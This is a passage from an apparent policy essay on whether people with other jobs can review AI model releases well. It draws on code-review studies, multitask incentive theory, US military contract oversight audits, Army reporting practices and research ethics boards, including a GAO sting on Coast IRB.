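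"Accuracy" here means only how often the tool correctly predicted who would do the review. The trial didn't count missed bugs, so it can't show whether the less busy reviewers were worse. Reviewers spent about as long on each change as before, and changes didn't get through review any faster, although Microsoft had reported 14 to 21% faster reviews with a similar method.

Hajari and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that there is "no direct tradeoff" between expertise and spreading the work evenly. In their simulations, giving reviews to people with the most to learn lowered expertise by 41%, but Microsoft's method, which looks for experts with few open reviews, raised it by 7% and spread the work more evenly. The busiest 20% of reviewers were doing about 80% of the reviews, so the projects evidently had knowledgeable people whom nobody was asking.

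The simulations assume that everyone follows the software's advice, and the Meta trial casts doubt on this. Peter Rigby, who worked on both studies, and his colleagues at Meta write that code authors can ignore such advice and leave the usual experts with most of the work. The trial is stronger evidence about what people do, but the simulations still show that spare expertise can exist. An AI company probably has less spare expertise than a large software project because it has far fewer qualified reviewers.

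### When a company rewards only one of two jobs

An expert's six hours can also change, depending partly on what her employer rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which are harder to measure.

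The reasoning applies to a researcher who both builds and reviews models. Her employer can see whether a model launches on time, but can't easily see how carefully she read a safety case. Suppose she gets a bonus for each hour's worth of progress on the model, and building and reviewing are equally tiring. Moving an hour from reviewing to building then raises her pay without tiring her more. The same is true of every other hour she spends reviewing, so in the simplest version of the economic model she moves all of them, however small the bonus is.

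Without the bonus she has no financial reason to prefer either task and will divide her time as her employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore show that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when the employer could measure one task perfectly well, provided that the unmeasured task is essential and people will do a reasonable amount of work without extra pay.

An employer can also protect the unmeasured task by removing whatever competes with it, as with the virologist who has protected Fridays. Another option is to split the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure and another the easiest, even if the two are equally able. The employer can then reward the second worker strongly without drawing attention away from the first worker's tasks. This is a good argument for dedicated reviewers.

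An important limit of the model is that its two workers are identical, so splitting the jobs between them loses no expertise. If only one person at the company understands a test, the model can't be used to decide whether she should stop building in order to review. The prediction that she would stop reviewing entirely is also extreme, since many researchers care about safety and would protect some time for it even at some personal sacrifice.

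The real-world evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes mostly from business. Electronics firms, for example, were more likely to employ their own sales staff than use independent agents when each person's sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory but comes from a very different setting from AI safety. Even if the effect is weaker than the theory predicts, it could still matter. In the illustrative model, cutting an expert's time from six hours to two lowers the chance of finding the flaw from 45% to 18%.

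### When a company really has to choose

Availability and expertise do trade off when very few people have the knowledge, the company needs it at short notice and those people keep it only by continuing their other work. Examples include a virologist who stays current by running experiments and the researcher who invented a training method that a new model is the first to use. The company can't hire a second such person before the launch at any salary, and a generalist with more time would still miss flaws they can't recognize. Two launches in the same week make the problem worse because the expert has to split their time between them.

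In other cases, a company creates the shortage through its staffing and scheduling choices. It might pay reviewers less than builders, give experts a bonus for launches, add reviewing to their existing duties, or set a launch date before asking when the reviewer is free. The company may have good reasons for these choices, such as saving money or time, but the expertise exists and the company could have had more of it.

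The trade-off between availability and expertise depends heavily on how far ahead a company plans. In the week before a launch, it has to work with the experts and free hours it already has. Over a year, it can hire, train a second reviewer on each subject, bring in specialists on secondment or combine part-time experts with full-time staff. A small developer with only one person who understands model testing has a harder problem, because nobody would be left to run the tests if she became a full-time reviewer.

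## Oversight given to people who already have another job

A company that adds reviewing to someone's existing duties gets a reviewer quickly without hiring anyone. Armies, government departments and businesses have done the same for other kinds of oversight, and auditors have described some of the results in detail. Many of these overseers also had little training, low rank or a short posting, so their failures weren't necessarily caused by having two jobs.

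### Soldiers who check contractors' work

The US military pays contractors to put up buildings, run dining halls and guard bases. In fiscal year 2011 the Department of Defense (DoD) committed more than $16 billion to contracts mainly for work in Afghanistan, where it had nearly as many contractors as troops. A contracting officer awards each contract and is responsible for the result, but often works far from the site. So the officer appoints a contracting officer's representative, typically someone from the unit that will use the building or service, to check the work and report back. Many representatives are soldiers, such as infantrymen or supply specialists, who do this on top of their primary military duty. They have no authority to change the price, quality or delivery date in the contract.

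The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined this arrangement in Afghanistan for *Operational Contract Support* (2012). Its auditors interviewed more than 150 representatives, commanders and contracting staff from over 30 organisations, took the representatives' online courses and attended a week of their classroom training. They visited whichever units were available, so the interviews can't show how often oversight failed. Many of the accounts of failure came from contracting officials, who had some reason to blame the representatives. But photographs and documents support several of these accounts, and some representatives described their own difficulties.

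Most of the representatives GAO interviewed did oversight as an additional duty, and they said they didn't always have time for it. One was responsible for more than a dozen construction projects going on almost simultaneously in different places. An inspector needs to be on site when workers pour the concrete for the footings or install the wiring and plumbing, because the finished building hides most of this work. The representative could not be there for each of these stages on every project. Officials said that in situations like this, construction went ahead without enough oversight and problems were sometimes discovered only when the building was complete.

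At another base, a contractor built a compound of five buildings outside the security wall, although the written requirements placed it inside. The compound cost $2.4 million, and nobody could use it. Contracting officials said this happened because the representative was managing too many contracts and lacked the time to oversee them. The representative would probably have caught the mistake by visiting once while the contractor was laying the foundations, so they must have had very little time for this contract or spent it on the wrong things.

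An existing military rule should have prevented this by requiring a unit's commander to sign a statement that any representative the unit nominated would have sufficient time. But there was no guidance on how many contracts one person could oversee, and Army officials told GAO that commanders, particularly in combat units, did not see contract management as a task for fighters. A commander could sign the statement in good faith and still need that soldier for a patrol on the day of the concrete pour.

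### Problems that more time would not have solved

The representatives also lacked technical knowledge, which more time for oversight would not have given them. At one base, a guard tower's stairs were so badly welded that they were unsafe to climb, and the military had to have them torn down and rebuilt. The representative did not know enough about construction to notice the defect early. A dining hall for 1,000 people went unused for a year because of electrical and plumbing faults that cost $190,000 to repair.

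Poor training caused other failures. Representatives often had to write the description of what a contractor should build, but their required courses didn't teach them how, and some copied text from old documents without adapting it. One description left out a dining facility's kitchen, so the contractor built the facility without one. One representative was ordering a contractor to do work without asking the contracting officer, and didn't know that he might be exceeding his powers. The contracting officer was supposed to train him for that contract but never did. Contracting officers told GAO that they were often too busy awarding contracts to give the part-time representatives this training.

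Units also rotated in and out of Afghanistan, and a departing representative sometimes left a gap in coverage. Representatives who had learned the job well soon went home, taking that knowledge with them.

DoD's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, reported similar problems across many more contracts. The inspector general's *Contingency Contracting* (2010), which drew on 34 earlier reports, lists warning signs of fraud and poor practice, including workloads that prevent officials from monitoring each contractor and officials certifying that goods have arrived without inspecting them. An update, *Contingency Contracting* (2012), covered 38 further reports and put oversight first in its list of the most common problems.

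The next batch of inspector-general reports, from 2012 to 2014, was no better, with 27 of 40 finding inadequate oversight (Peel and Acevedo, 2016, *An Analysis of Army Contract Administration with Regard to Contracting Officer's Representatives*). The inspector general often investigates at the request of managers or Congress, who may already suspect a problem, so these reports don't show that oversight failed on 68% of all contracts. Peel and Acevedo also interviewed representatives, their supervisors and commanders, and concluded that there were too few staff, training remained inadequate, managers nominated people without technical knowledge, and commanders didn't understand what the job required. These problems would still do harm if the representatives had no other job.

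### What the military changed

DoD agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations. According to GAO, by March 2013 the command that awarded many of the contracts in Afghanistan had 23 construction specialists to help representatives. It had also hired a manager as a single point of contact for them. GAO judged that DoD had carried out three of the recommendations but not the one on the representatives' training, which still included little or nothing on how to write a description of the work.

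A March 2015 DoD instruction requires contracting officers to ensure that each representative can "dedicate sufficient time" to every contract. It sets no maximum number of contracts, because contracts differ in size and complexity, and leaves the limit to the officer's judgement. This is reasonable, since one hospital could take more checking than ten deliveries of bottled water. But "sufficient" is difficult to enforce, and the earlier rule used the same word.

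The military therefore kept oversight as an additional duty and gave the people doing it more expert help. A later audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Designation of Contracting Officer's Representatives and Oversight Framework Could Be Improved* (2016), suggests that such an arrangement can work. It examined 16 contracts in Afghanistan and concluded that the contracting officer's representatives and their colleagues in the country could oversee 12 of them effectively. The representatives generally met the training requirements.

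The four exceptions had different causes. One contract had no plan for checking quality. On another, the official in Afghanistan had received no guidance from the representative, who was based elsewhere. The other two shared a representative who also had several other contracts and many other duties, and may not have had enough time for them all. The 2015 instruction evidently had not ended such workloads.

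The auditors did not choose the 16 contracts by statistical sampling, so the result can't be used to measure improvement since GAO's visit. Their conclusion that oversight *could* be effective on 12 of the contracts is also not a count of the defects that representatives found or missed. Still, if a second job made good oversight impossible, the auditors should have found problems on far more than four contracts.

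### Advocates for victims of sexual assault

In the US military, supporting victims of sexual assault is also often an additional duty. A victim advocate helps victims get care and understand their options, and a response coordinator organises this support. Neither reviews evidence, so the comparison with AI releases is looser than it is for contract oversight. But victims may need help at any hour, so these roles are a demanding test of whether people with another job can be available when needed.

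About 20,000 service members experience sexual assault each year, and fewer than 8,000 report it. In 2021 the Pentagon's Independent Review Commission examined how the military handled the problem, and said its report reflected service members' own voices. Its staff met over 600 people in 90 days, including survivors, researchers, commanders and advocates, according to the Air Force Sustainment Center's *Sexual assaults will no longer be prosecuted by commanders*.

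Lynn Rosenthal, who chaired the commission, said at a press briefing that most victim advocates held the role as a collateral duty (Joint Base San Antonio). They were often service members with limited training, according to Military Times' *A professionalized military sexual assault and response program*. The commission proposed "largely eliminating part-time and collateral-duty victim advocates", as quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021). It also wanted to professionalize the whole response workforce and move coordinators and advocates outside the commands they served in.

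That last change addresses independence, which a full-time post wouldn't provide. According to PBS NewsHour, 64% of victims who reported an assault faced retaliation. An advocate who answers to the same commander as the victim could come under pressure even if advocacy is her only job. The commission wanted to change the advocates' hours, training and place in the hierarchy all at once, so if victims' care later improved, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

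The commission's evidence has a similar limitation. Testimony from over 600 people can't measure how much of the trouble came from advocates having another job, though it can give a detailed picture of how the system treats victims and is probably the best way to learn about failures that were never recorded. The commission seems to have recognised that the workforce needed closer study, since it asked for a further review of it within three months, and for the military to act on the results within another six.

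The commission would still allow the additional duty in austere places where troops are deployed, and the Army's version of the change exempts isolated installations, according to the U.S. Army's *Significant Changes Ahead for the Army Based on the SECDEF’s 90-Day IRC*. A small outpost may have too few cases to keep a full-time advocate busy, and a victim there is probably better off with a part-timer nearby than with a specialist on another continent. A small AI developer that releases one frontier model a year might have a similar reason not to employ a full-time reviewer.

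DoD's Office of People Analytics has since surveyed coordinators, advocates and the lawyers who represent victims, in its *2024 QuickCompass of Sexual Assault Response Personnel*. A survey like this can show whether staff feel overworked or badly trained, but researchers would also have to compare what happened to the victims to learn whether full-time advocates give better support.

### Data protection and compliance officers

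A data protection officer resembles an internal AI reviewer more closely than a soldier or a victim advocate does. European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on privacy law and monitors their compliance. The officer therefore has to judge the conduct of his or her own employer.

The regulation lets the officer do other work as long as it does not create a conflict of interest. The employer must provide the necessary resources, and may not instruct the officer on how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an officer at the German chipmaker X-FAB Dresden who also chaired the company's works council, which represents employees. The court ruled that a conflict may exist if the officer's other role involves deciding why and how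 the organisation uses personal data. A head of marketing who chooses what information to collect about customers, for example, would have to judge her own decisions.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, later coordinated a joint investigation by 25 authorities into the position of these officers. It published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action. Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most officers said they had the skills they needed, received training, had clear tasks and could act independently, according to a law firm summary, A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). The EDPB found this encouraging, but its concerns included insufficient resources and conflicts of interest, and it recommended ways to strengthen the officers' role.

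These are the officers' own opinions of their work. Officers who know too little to notice a privacy problem may also be unaware of that gap in their knowledge, and officers answering a regulator have a reason to avoid embarrassing their employer. The favourable majority also includes officers with no other job, so it can't show how well those who have one manage. Even so, the survey makes it harder to argue that nobody with another job can do the role.

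In November 2020, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment firms, issued an alert about weaknesses they had found in investment advisers' compliance programmes. Some chief compliance officers had numerous other responsibilities, either in the same firm or elsewhere, and did not appear to spend enough time on compliance.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the European results. The American examiners listed deficiencies and didn't report how many officers with several roles were doing well, while the Europeans asked officers about their own position. An outside examiner can discover that a compliance officer never tested a procedure, even if the officer sincerely believes that everything is fine. An AI company therefore has reason not to rely only on its reviewers' word that they have enough time.

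### Separating the second job from what comes with it

The best way to measure the effect of a second job would be to follow the same overseers with and without one. The studies of company directors come close because they track how oversight changes when a director suddenly has more to do elsewhere. The evidence on military contracts and victim advocates includes no such comparison, but the US State Department's audit of its own contracting officer's representatives comes closer to one than most.

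The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of State Selection and Positioning of Contracting Officer’s Representatives* (2014) examined who was overseeing one large contract from each of four bureaus. The amounts in the table are what the department committed in fiscal years 2010 to 2012.

| Contract | Amount | Representative's other work | Where the representative worked | Verdict on oversight |
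|---|---|---|---|---|
| New embassy in Jakarta | $302 million | None | On the building site | Adequate |
| Aircraft operations and training in several countries | $1.24 billion | No other contracts | Florida, with 55 monitors there and abroad | Adequate |
| Medical care for US staff in Iraq | $136 million | Overseeing contracts was the main job | Baghdad | Adequate |
| Support for peacekeeping in Africa | $104 million | Coordinating security programmes across a region | Washington | Inadequate |

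Wider duties may not be the only reason the two representatives on the African contract did worse than their colleagues. The auditors thought that concentrating on a single contract had "likely helped" the representatives on the aircraft contract, but the two on the African contract differed from their colleagues in other ways too. The representative in Jakarta had over 25 years of experience in construction, and the one in charge of the aircraft contract had 28 years in aviation. The bureau had picked the two for Africa for their backgrounds and technical qualifications, but the auditors could not establish whether either had enough experience overseeing contracts. One was on a one-year temporary assignment, and the other was on loan from the Army for three years.

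Distance was probably the most serious problem. Neither representative worked in Africa, so they relied on other contractors in Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to tell them whether equipment and training had arrived. More contractors in Washington checked the invoices. One representative told the auditors that he could not do his job without this help. The bureau insisted that the contractors only advised. The auditors replied that the representatives relied on them too much to make independent decisions, and noted that a contractor had drafted the bureau's response to the audit.

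Oversight of the medical contract in Iraq was adequate, so difficult surroundings alone don't explain the failure. The representative there lived in Baghdad and aimed to visit every site every three months, but because of security problems he managed it only every four. Still, there were only four contracts, and the worst differed from the others in at least four ways, so we can't tell how much the representatives' wider duties mattered.

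Some of the faults that people attribute to a second job can also occur among full-time specialists. In Afghanistan, the Defense Contract Management Agency had full-time staff to check quality, and GAO noted that they trained and mentored the part-time representatives on the agency's contracts. But the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Needs to Improve Oversight of the Afghan National Police Training/Mentoring* (2013) found that on a $1.2 billion contract the agency's staff had not carried out quality checks considered critical to the mission, reviewed the oversight records or properly trained the representatives.

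The effect of rank is harder to assess, because none of these audits compares senior and junior overseers doing the same work. The main representative in Jakarta held a grade equivalent to GS-15, the top of the ordinary US civil service scale, which may have helped him get answers from a contractor. A junior soldier in Afghanistan might find it harder to insist that a contractor redo a wall, or to tell a commander that a patrol should go without him.

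Some of these problems may also result from the second job. A soldier with full military duties has less time for a construction course, and a commander who regards oversight as a minor chore has little reason to send him on one. If so, treating poor training as a completely separate cause would understate the harm that additional duties do. But a commander who thought contracts were somebody else's business might also neglect the training of a full-time representative.

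The representative with more than a dozen projects is the clearest case of too little time, because neither training nor seniority would have let one person attend several concrete pours at once. The compound outside the wall is probably another, though that relies on officials' opinions about the cause. The weak staircase is better evidence of a lack of expertise, and the missing kitchen is better evidence of a lack of training. The victim advocates are the hardest to classify, because those with a second job usually also had limited training and lacked independence.

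### When a second job worked

Successes are harder to find than failures because auditors seldom write at length about what went well. The largest group of successes is the 12 contracts in the 2016 audit, but the published summary doesn't describe what their overseers did differently. The State Department's audit gives more detail about two deputies, whom the department calls alternate representatives.

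The deputy on the Iraqi medical contract also managed programmes and oversaw other contracts. He took over the medical contract only when the main representative was travelling, as in December 2012 and May 2013. The deputy on the Jakarta project was an engineer in Washington who had worked in government procurement for 28 years. He was also the deputy for embassies in Serbia and Sierra Leone. He coordinated the design work, which he could do from headquarters. When he had to approve an invoice, he asked the government's construction manager in Jakarta to confirm that the contractor had finished the work.

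Both deputies knew the subject well. Each had a limited task and a colleague on site or in the country whose main job was to follow the contract, so neither deputy had to be in two places at once. The auditors had fairly little evidence that this worked. For Jakarta they checked the only invoice the contractor had submitted so far, and for Iraq one month's. They found that the government had reviewed these properly, but couldn't tell from them how the deputies would handle a major defect.

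An employer also needs to know which of its people are overloaded, but the State Department didn't track this. Its system listed the 1,912 people qualified to oversee contracts in September 2012, but not which contracts each person was overseeing. The bureau in charge of embassy buildings had 58 people working as representatives and another 295 who held the certificate but were doing other things. The list would have shown plenty of qualified people, but not whether one of the 58 had far too much to do. DoD already had a system that tracked a representative's assignments across contracts. The State Department told its auditors that it had added this information to its own system.

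It was also unclear how the department would know if a representative neglected the work. Contracting officers said they checked only that a nominee had a valid certificate and would feel uncomfortable rejecting anyone who had one. Some representatives' annual appraisals did not cover their oversight duties, and the auditors warned that people who aren't held accountable for this work may not do it well or on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about rewarding only one of two tasks also suggests that the unrewarded task may be neglected.

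### How senior AI staff compare

As far as outsiders can tell, the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also review on top of demanding main jobs. They too seem liable to face several urgent tasks at once, as the representative with a dozen building sites did. Neither company's policies limit how many reviews one person can take on at a time.

Senior AI staff also depend on other people's accounts. A member of OpenAI's group reads evaluators' reports, much as the representatives in Washington relied on what contractors told them about deliveries in Africa. The OpenAI reviewer is in a better position because she can talk to the evaluators in person or ask for a test to be repeated. But if she has only an hour for the report, she may do neither, and her approval will then depend on the evaluators having got everything right.

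Rank and training should be much smaller problems. A chief science officer doesn't need a 40-hour course to understand what a model is, and can get an answer from almost anyone in the company. Failures like the bad weld are therefore less likely when the evidence concerns how a model was trained or tested, but they are still possible when it concerns pathogens, unless the group consults a specialist. A virologist brought in from outside would know the subject but could have too little standing to hold up a launch.

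OpenAI's reviewers are only partly comparable to military representatives on short postings. OpenAI appoints its reviewers for one year, about as long as some military tours, but it can reappoint them. A member who leaves the group will often still work at the company and can explain an old decision to a successor. When a military unit goes home from Afghanistan, its representative leaves too, and is no longer there to explain a project such as a half-finished dining hall.

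The soldiers' task was easier in one respect, because their units were going to live in the buildings they inspected. They had every reason to want sound walls and working showers, yet oversight still failed when they lacked time or knowledge. A senior AI researcher may want a model to be safe just as much, but her company also benefits from launching it, and she may have helped build it. Staff in that position may find it even harder to make time for unwelcome questions.

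Europe's rule for data protection officers would be useful here. It lets officers hold a second job, but not one in which they decide the things they have to check. Under an equivalent rule, a research director could review another team's models, but not a model whose training she had directed. A chief science officer who sets the direction of all the company's research would have difficulty qualifying to review any of its models.

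Mistakes in a building are also easier to discover than mistakes in an AI review. Anyone who walks into a dining hall can see that it has no kitchen, and DoD staff in Afghanistan could give GAO's auditors a photograph of a wall with holes in it. If a busy AI reviewer misses that evaluators left out an important test, the model may cause no trouble for months, or nobody may trace the harm back to the release decision. An AI company could therefore believe for much longer than an army could that its part-time reviewers were coping. To find out sooner, it could have someone with more time repeat a few completed reviews and compare the results.

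## How a review becomes perfunctory

A reviewer who has run out of time can still sign the recommendation. The review is then likely to be perfunctory, meaning it completes the required steps without the scrutiny that could change the decision. For instance, if the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) skimmed both reports on a model and recommended deployment, they would still have followed the procedure.

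Economists use the word similarly. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) contrast perfunctory performance, which meets the letter of a contract, with consummate performance, which meets its spirit. A court can enforce only the letter. In their example, a judge can determine whether a wedding caterer provided food, but not whether the cake was good. An auditor at an AI company has the same difficulty, because signatures show that the reviewers received the reports but not how hard they looked for mistakes.

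Hart and Moore attribute minimal effort to resentment. In their model, people compare what they get with the best outcome their contract allowed. If they fall short of it by a, they cut corners until the other side has lost θa, where θ is above 0 and at most 1. Suppose a researcher's contract lets her employer assign her a month of either research or reviewing, and the research is worth $1,000 more to her. If the employer chooses reviewing and θ is 0.5, she cuts corners until the employer has lost $500. A contract that fixed her reviewing hours in advance would leave her nothing to resent, but the employer couldn't change those hours when an unexpected model needed review.

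Hart and Moore assumed this behaviour and did not test it. A later experiment, *Contracts as Reference Points: Experimental Evidence*, confirmed the trade-off they predicted between rigid and flexible contracts. Even so, resentment probably explains only some perfunctory reviews. In their model, doing a job well takes about as much effort as doing the minimum, whereas reading a safety case properly can take days longer than skimming it. A reviewer with no grievance may skim because they don't have the time.

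### Reviews that fail for other reasons

A dangerous model can get through review even when the reviewers take their time. An incompetent review fails because the reviewer doesn't know enough to notice the flaw, as with the badly welded stairs in Afghanistan.

In a captured review, the reviewer has a stake in approval or answers to someone who does. Some boards that approve medical experiments are private companies paid by the firms whose experiments they judge. A board member who owns shares in such a company earns more if customers come back, and may find reasons to approve an experiment even after reading every page.

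In an overruled review, the reviewer notices a problem and the decision-makers go ahead anyway. OpenAI did something close to this when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease.

These failures can look the same from outside, since in each case the company completes a review, releases the model and later has to explain what went wrong, but they need different remedies. More time helps a perfunctory reviewer, but an incompetent one needs a specialist's help, a captured one needs independence and an overruled one needs authority. A single review can also fail in several of these ways. For example, a reviewer who expects the chief executive to overrule her has less reason to read carefully.

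### From too many duties to an empty signature

Overload can turn a real check into a formality in five steps:

1. An organisation gives people more duties than they have hours for.
2. They ration their attention, doing some duties properly and others barely.
3. A signed form takes the place of the check it was meant to record.
4. Most of the unchecked approvals cause no visible harm.
5. Superiors see completed forms and add more duties.

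The best evidence, from the US Army, supports the steps as far as the signed form fairly directly, but the last two steps are mostly inference.

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) examines what officers do when they can't meet all the Army's requirements. Wong and Gerras, both retired officers who work at the US Army War College, spoke with "scores" of officers and some civilians, including captains at two bases, majors at a third, Pentagon staff, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

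The shortage of time is the best-documented step. Wong and Gerras cite a comparison of required and available training days from *Stifled Innovation?* (Wong 2002), a study based mostly on research by a task force of War College students. Subtracting 109 days for weekends, holidays and similar breaks left 256 days a year for training. The researchers found more than 100 separate training requirements in the directives that reach a company commander from every level between Army headquarters and the brigade. Meeting them all would take 297 days, 41 more than the commander had.

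Of the 297 days, 254 were for training related to the unit's military mission, so bureaucratic clutter doesn't explain the excess. Cutting the other 43 days in half would still have left commanders about 20 days short, and many of them told Wong that the courses that filled those 43 days were valuable too. An AI company could overload its reviewers in the same way, by giving them too many duties that are each worth doing.

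The figure of 297 depends on estimates of how long each requirement takes, and it would be too high if one exercise could meet two requirements. But later inspections led to a similar conclusion. According to Wong and Gerras, the Army's inspector general reported in 2012 that companies preparing for deployment could not complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of the 16 locations inspected.

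### How officers coped

Commanders gave priority to the training they thought their soldiers would need. One told Wong that when a unit cancelled a course or cut it in half, it was usually one on treating others with consideration. Another officer told Wong and Gerras that people can do two or three things properly in a day, so if they are given 20, they will do most of them badly and hope nobody asks about the rest. Patent examiners made a similar choice when their hours fell and did less of their own searching.

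Rationing alone need not be dishonest. The officers could have reported that they had done 85% of the training, but they rarely felt free to. One explained that every other commander would somehow report 100%, so an honest one would look like a failure. Officers therefore reported training that hadn't happened. A captain described nine-man squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times, once in each man's name, so that everyone got a certificate. Another unit gathered its soldiers around a radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and counted this as its quarterly training on sexual assault.

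Performance appraisals are probably the closest parallel to an AI review, because several people sign for the same event. Army rules required a senior officer to meet each subordinate for counselling every quarter, and three people confirmed on a form that the meetings took place. Wong and Gerras write that the quarterly meetings were extremely rare. Officers made up the dates, avoiding weekends. The two extra signatures added no protection, because all three signers knew how the system worked.

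Wong and Gerras think that repeated signing weakens people's sense that a signature is a promise. They call this "ethical fading". Distance makes it easier, so an officer who would never lie to a commander's face may tell the same lie by ticking a box. Some officers also told themselves they were protecting their soldiers from pointless work. Most of the officers in these discussions seem to have considered themselves honest, which suggests that an AI company couldn't solve the problem just by choosing reviewers of good character.

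Officers didn't treat every report this way. They said that calls to evacuate casualties were prompt and accurate because everyone understood what they were for. A person reviewing AI models will probably take a company's most powerful new model seriously for the same reason. The review is more likely to become perfunctory for the tenth update to a familiar model, or for an agent intended only for staff, because the reviewer expects to find nothing. People also disagree about what counts as trivial. Some officers thought it acceptable not to report a gun going off by accident, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline.

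### When nothing seems to go wrong

Reviewers who sign off without reading rarely face immediate consequences. If, for example, one release in 50 had a serious flaw, a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 49 times out of 50 and would look more efficient than a colleague who spent a week on each. Nobody has measured how this affects people who review AI models, but people who skip a check without consequences will probably skip it again.

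The Army discussions give this step some indirect support. One captain reported for months that 90% of his unit's vehicles were ready, although he believed they would all break down if he had to move them the next day. He never had to, so the number never mattered. Another had sent up hundreds of illustrated incident reports from a war zone without knowing where any of them went, and he began to copy old ones when a new incident looked similar.

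The final step, in which completed forms encourage superiors to add duties, is plausible but unproven. Wong and Gerras compare the Army to a compulsive hoarder that adds requirements and almost never discards any. A commander who sees 100% completion has no obvious reason to refuse another requirement. But several Pentagon staff told Wong and Gerras that they already knew the figures were wrong, and one had sent in false figures himself in an earlier post. If superiors know this and add duties anyway, the forms can't be misleading them much. The Army may instead be adding courses because of scandals, political pressure or each office's sincere belief that its own subject is essential.

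The forms could also do harm even if nobody believes them. An officer at headquarters who wants to cut requirements needs evidence that units can't meet them all, but the official record shows that they do.

Discussions are a good way to learn how people evade a rule, since nobody writes it down, but they can't show how common the practice is. Wong and Gerras don't give an exact number of participants, explain how they chose them or estimate what share of reports were false, so their evidence doesn't fully support their claim that officers routinely lie. They say that officers first denied any dishonesty and usually began to admit it about 20 minutes into a conversation, so persistent questioning may have led some to exaggerate. But officers had little to gain by confessing, and captains, colonels and the staff who received the reports all told the same stories.

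The Army's history also complicates the argument that a recent sharp increase in duties caused the false reports. A War College study in 1970 had already found inaccurate reporting throughout the Army. Overload may have been the cause then too, since a captain quoted in the study blamed impossible demands from above. But a long-standing habit of telling superiors what they want to hear would fit the evidence about as well.

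Senior AI staff have more power than an Army captain to refuse a task, and a few large reviews a year are very different from a hundred courses. But a requirement that nobody feels able to report as unfinished could affect them in the same way. If a company's release form has a space for "reviewed" but none for "read the summary only", a hurried reviewer has to choose between delaying a launch and signing for work she didn't do.

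### Boards that approve medical experiments

Research ethics committees are closer to AI reviewers than Army trainers are, because the committees read evidence about possible harm and decide whether work may go ahead. In the United States they are called institutional review boards. A board examines the plan for an experiment on people, weighs the risks against the benefits and checks that the consent form explains them. It can approve the plan, require changes or reject it. The members of a hospital or university board are mostly doctors, scientists and other staff who serve alongside their main jobs.

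*Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, concluded that the boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise", especially at large institutions. Boards had more proposals to read and often struggled to find scientists who understood them. They were also supposed to keep checking experiments they had approved, but often had no time to go beyond what the report calls "perfunctory obligations".

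The investigators gathered information from about 75 boards, visited six large medical research centres and sat in on meetings. They did not audit any board's decisions, and they said they were not claiming widespread harm to patients. Two professional associations objected that some of the wording was more alarming than the methods justified, while the campaign group Public Citizen thought the investigation should have gone further. The evidence is good enough to show that boards were under strain, but not how many dangerous experiments they approved as a result.

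An earlier inquiry by the same office examined trials of four experimental medical devices and found problems with the boards' oversight in all four. In one trial, doctors implanted the device in three times as many people as the board had approved. Another trial continued for six weeks after the board suspended it. Boards with no time to look at an experiment again would have been unlikely to discover either problem.

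The 1998 investigation also supports the idea that harmless approvals hide poor reviewing. Boards rarely examined how well they did their job, and judged themselves mainly by the lapses and complaints that reached them. A board that heard of few problems could conclude that it was working well when it wasn't looking for them. Nearly two years later, the inspector general said few of the recommended reforms had been enacted, according to CancerNetwork.

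### A fictitious device

GAO, the congressional auditor, later tested three of these private boards by sending them a plan for a fake study that no careful reviewer should have approved. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that his investigators had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence and a product to help women heal after surgery. The plan was vague in important places, and the product resembled several that the government classes as posing a significant risk.

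Two of the boards refused to approve the experiment. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, which didn't exist. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark the incisions, and one of its members later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for simpler language in the consent form, then approved the experiment by seven votes to none and described the product in its minutes as "probably very safe".

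That board had accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the product for sale. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of a March 2009 hearing, identifies the board as Coast IRB. According to the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, a doctor on the board had questioned the claim, but nobody followed up. The doctor wrote that the answer would not have changed his recommendation. The board's chair relied on that recommendation and voted without having read the full plan.

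When Congress asked Coast for its documents five months later, Coast's staff took four to five hours to establish that the whole thing was a sham. They evidently could have discovered this before the vote. The review therefore looks more perfunctory than incompetent, though the doctor's indifference to the FDA's view also suggests poor judgement.

Coast was a for-profit company whose business was reviewing, so its failure can't be explained by reviewers having to fit the work around a main job. The company chose to work fast. Its chief executive said that the board usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a plan, and its advertising included a customer's praise for its speed. Commercial pressure doesn't fully explain the failure either, because the two boards that refused the experiment were also private. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports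 that Coast announced the next month that it would close.

Coast's chief executive was right to complain that GAO had tested only three boards. The investigators had also picked boards with relatively light paperwork, so one approval out of three doesn't show how often boards fail. But because approval was known to be the wrong answer, the test could prove that a registered board with a full set of minutes had approved an experiment almost without checking it, which interviews with 75 boards could not.

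None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged licence or invented career. Even the careful reviewers examined the plan but trusted that the researcher was who he claimed to be. Someone reviewing an AI model may similarly question what evaluators' test scores mean without asking whether the evaluators ran the tests as described.

### When one empty check supports another

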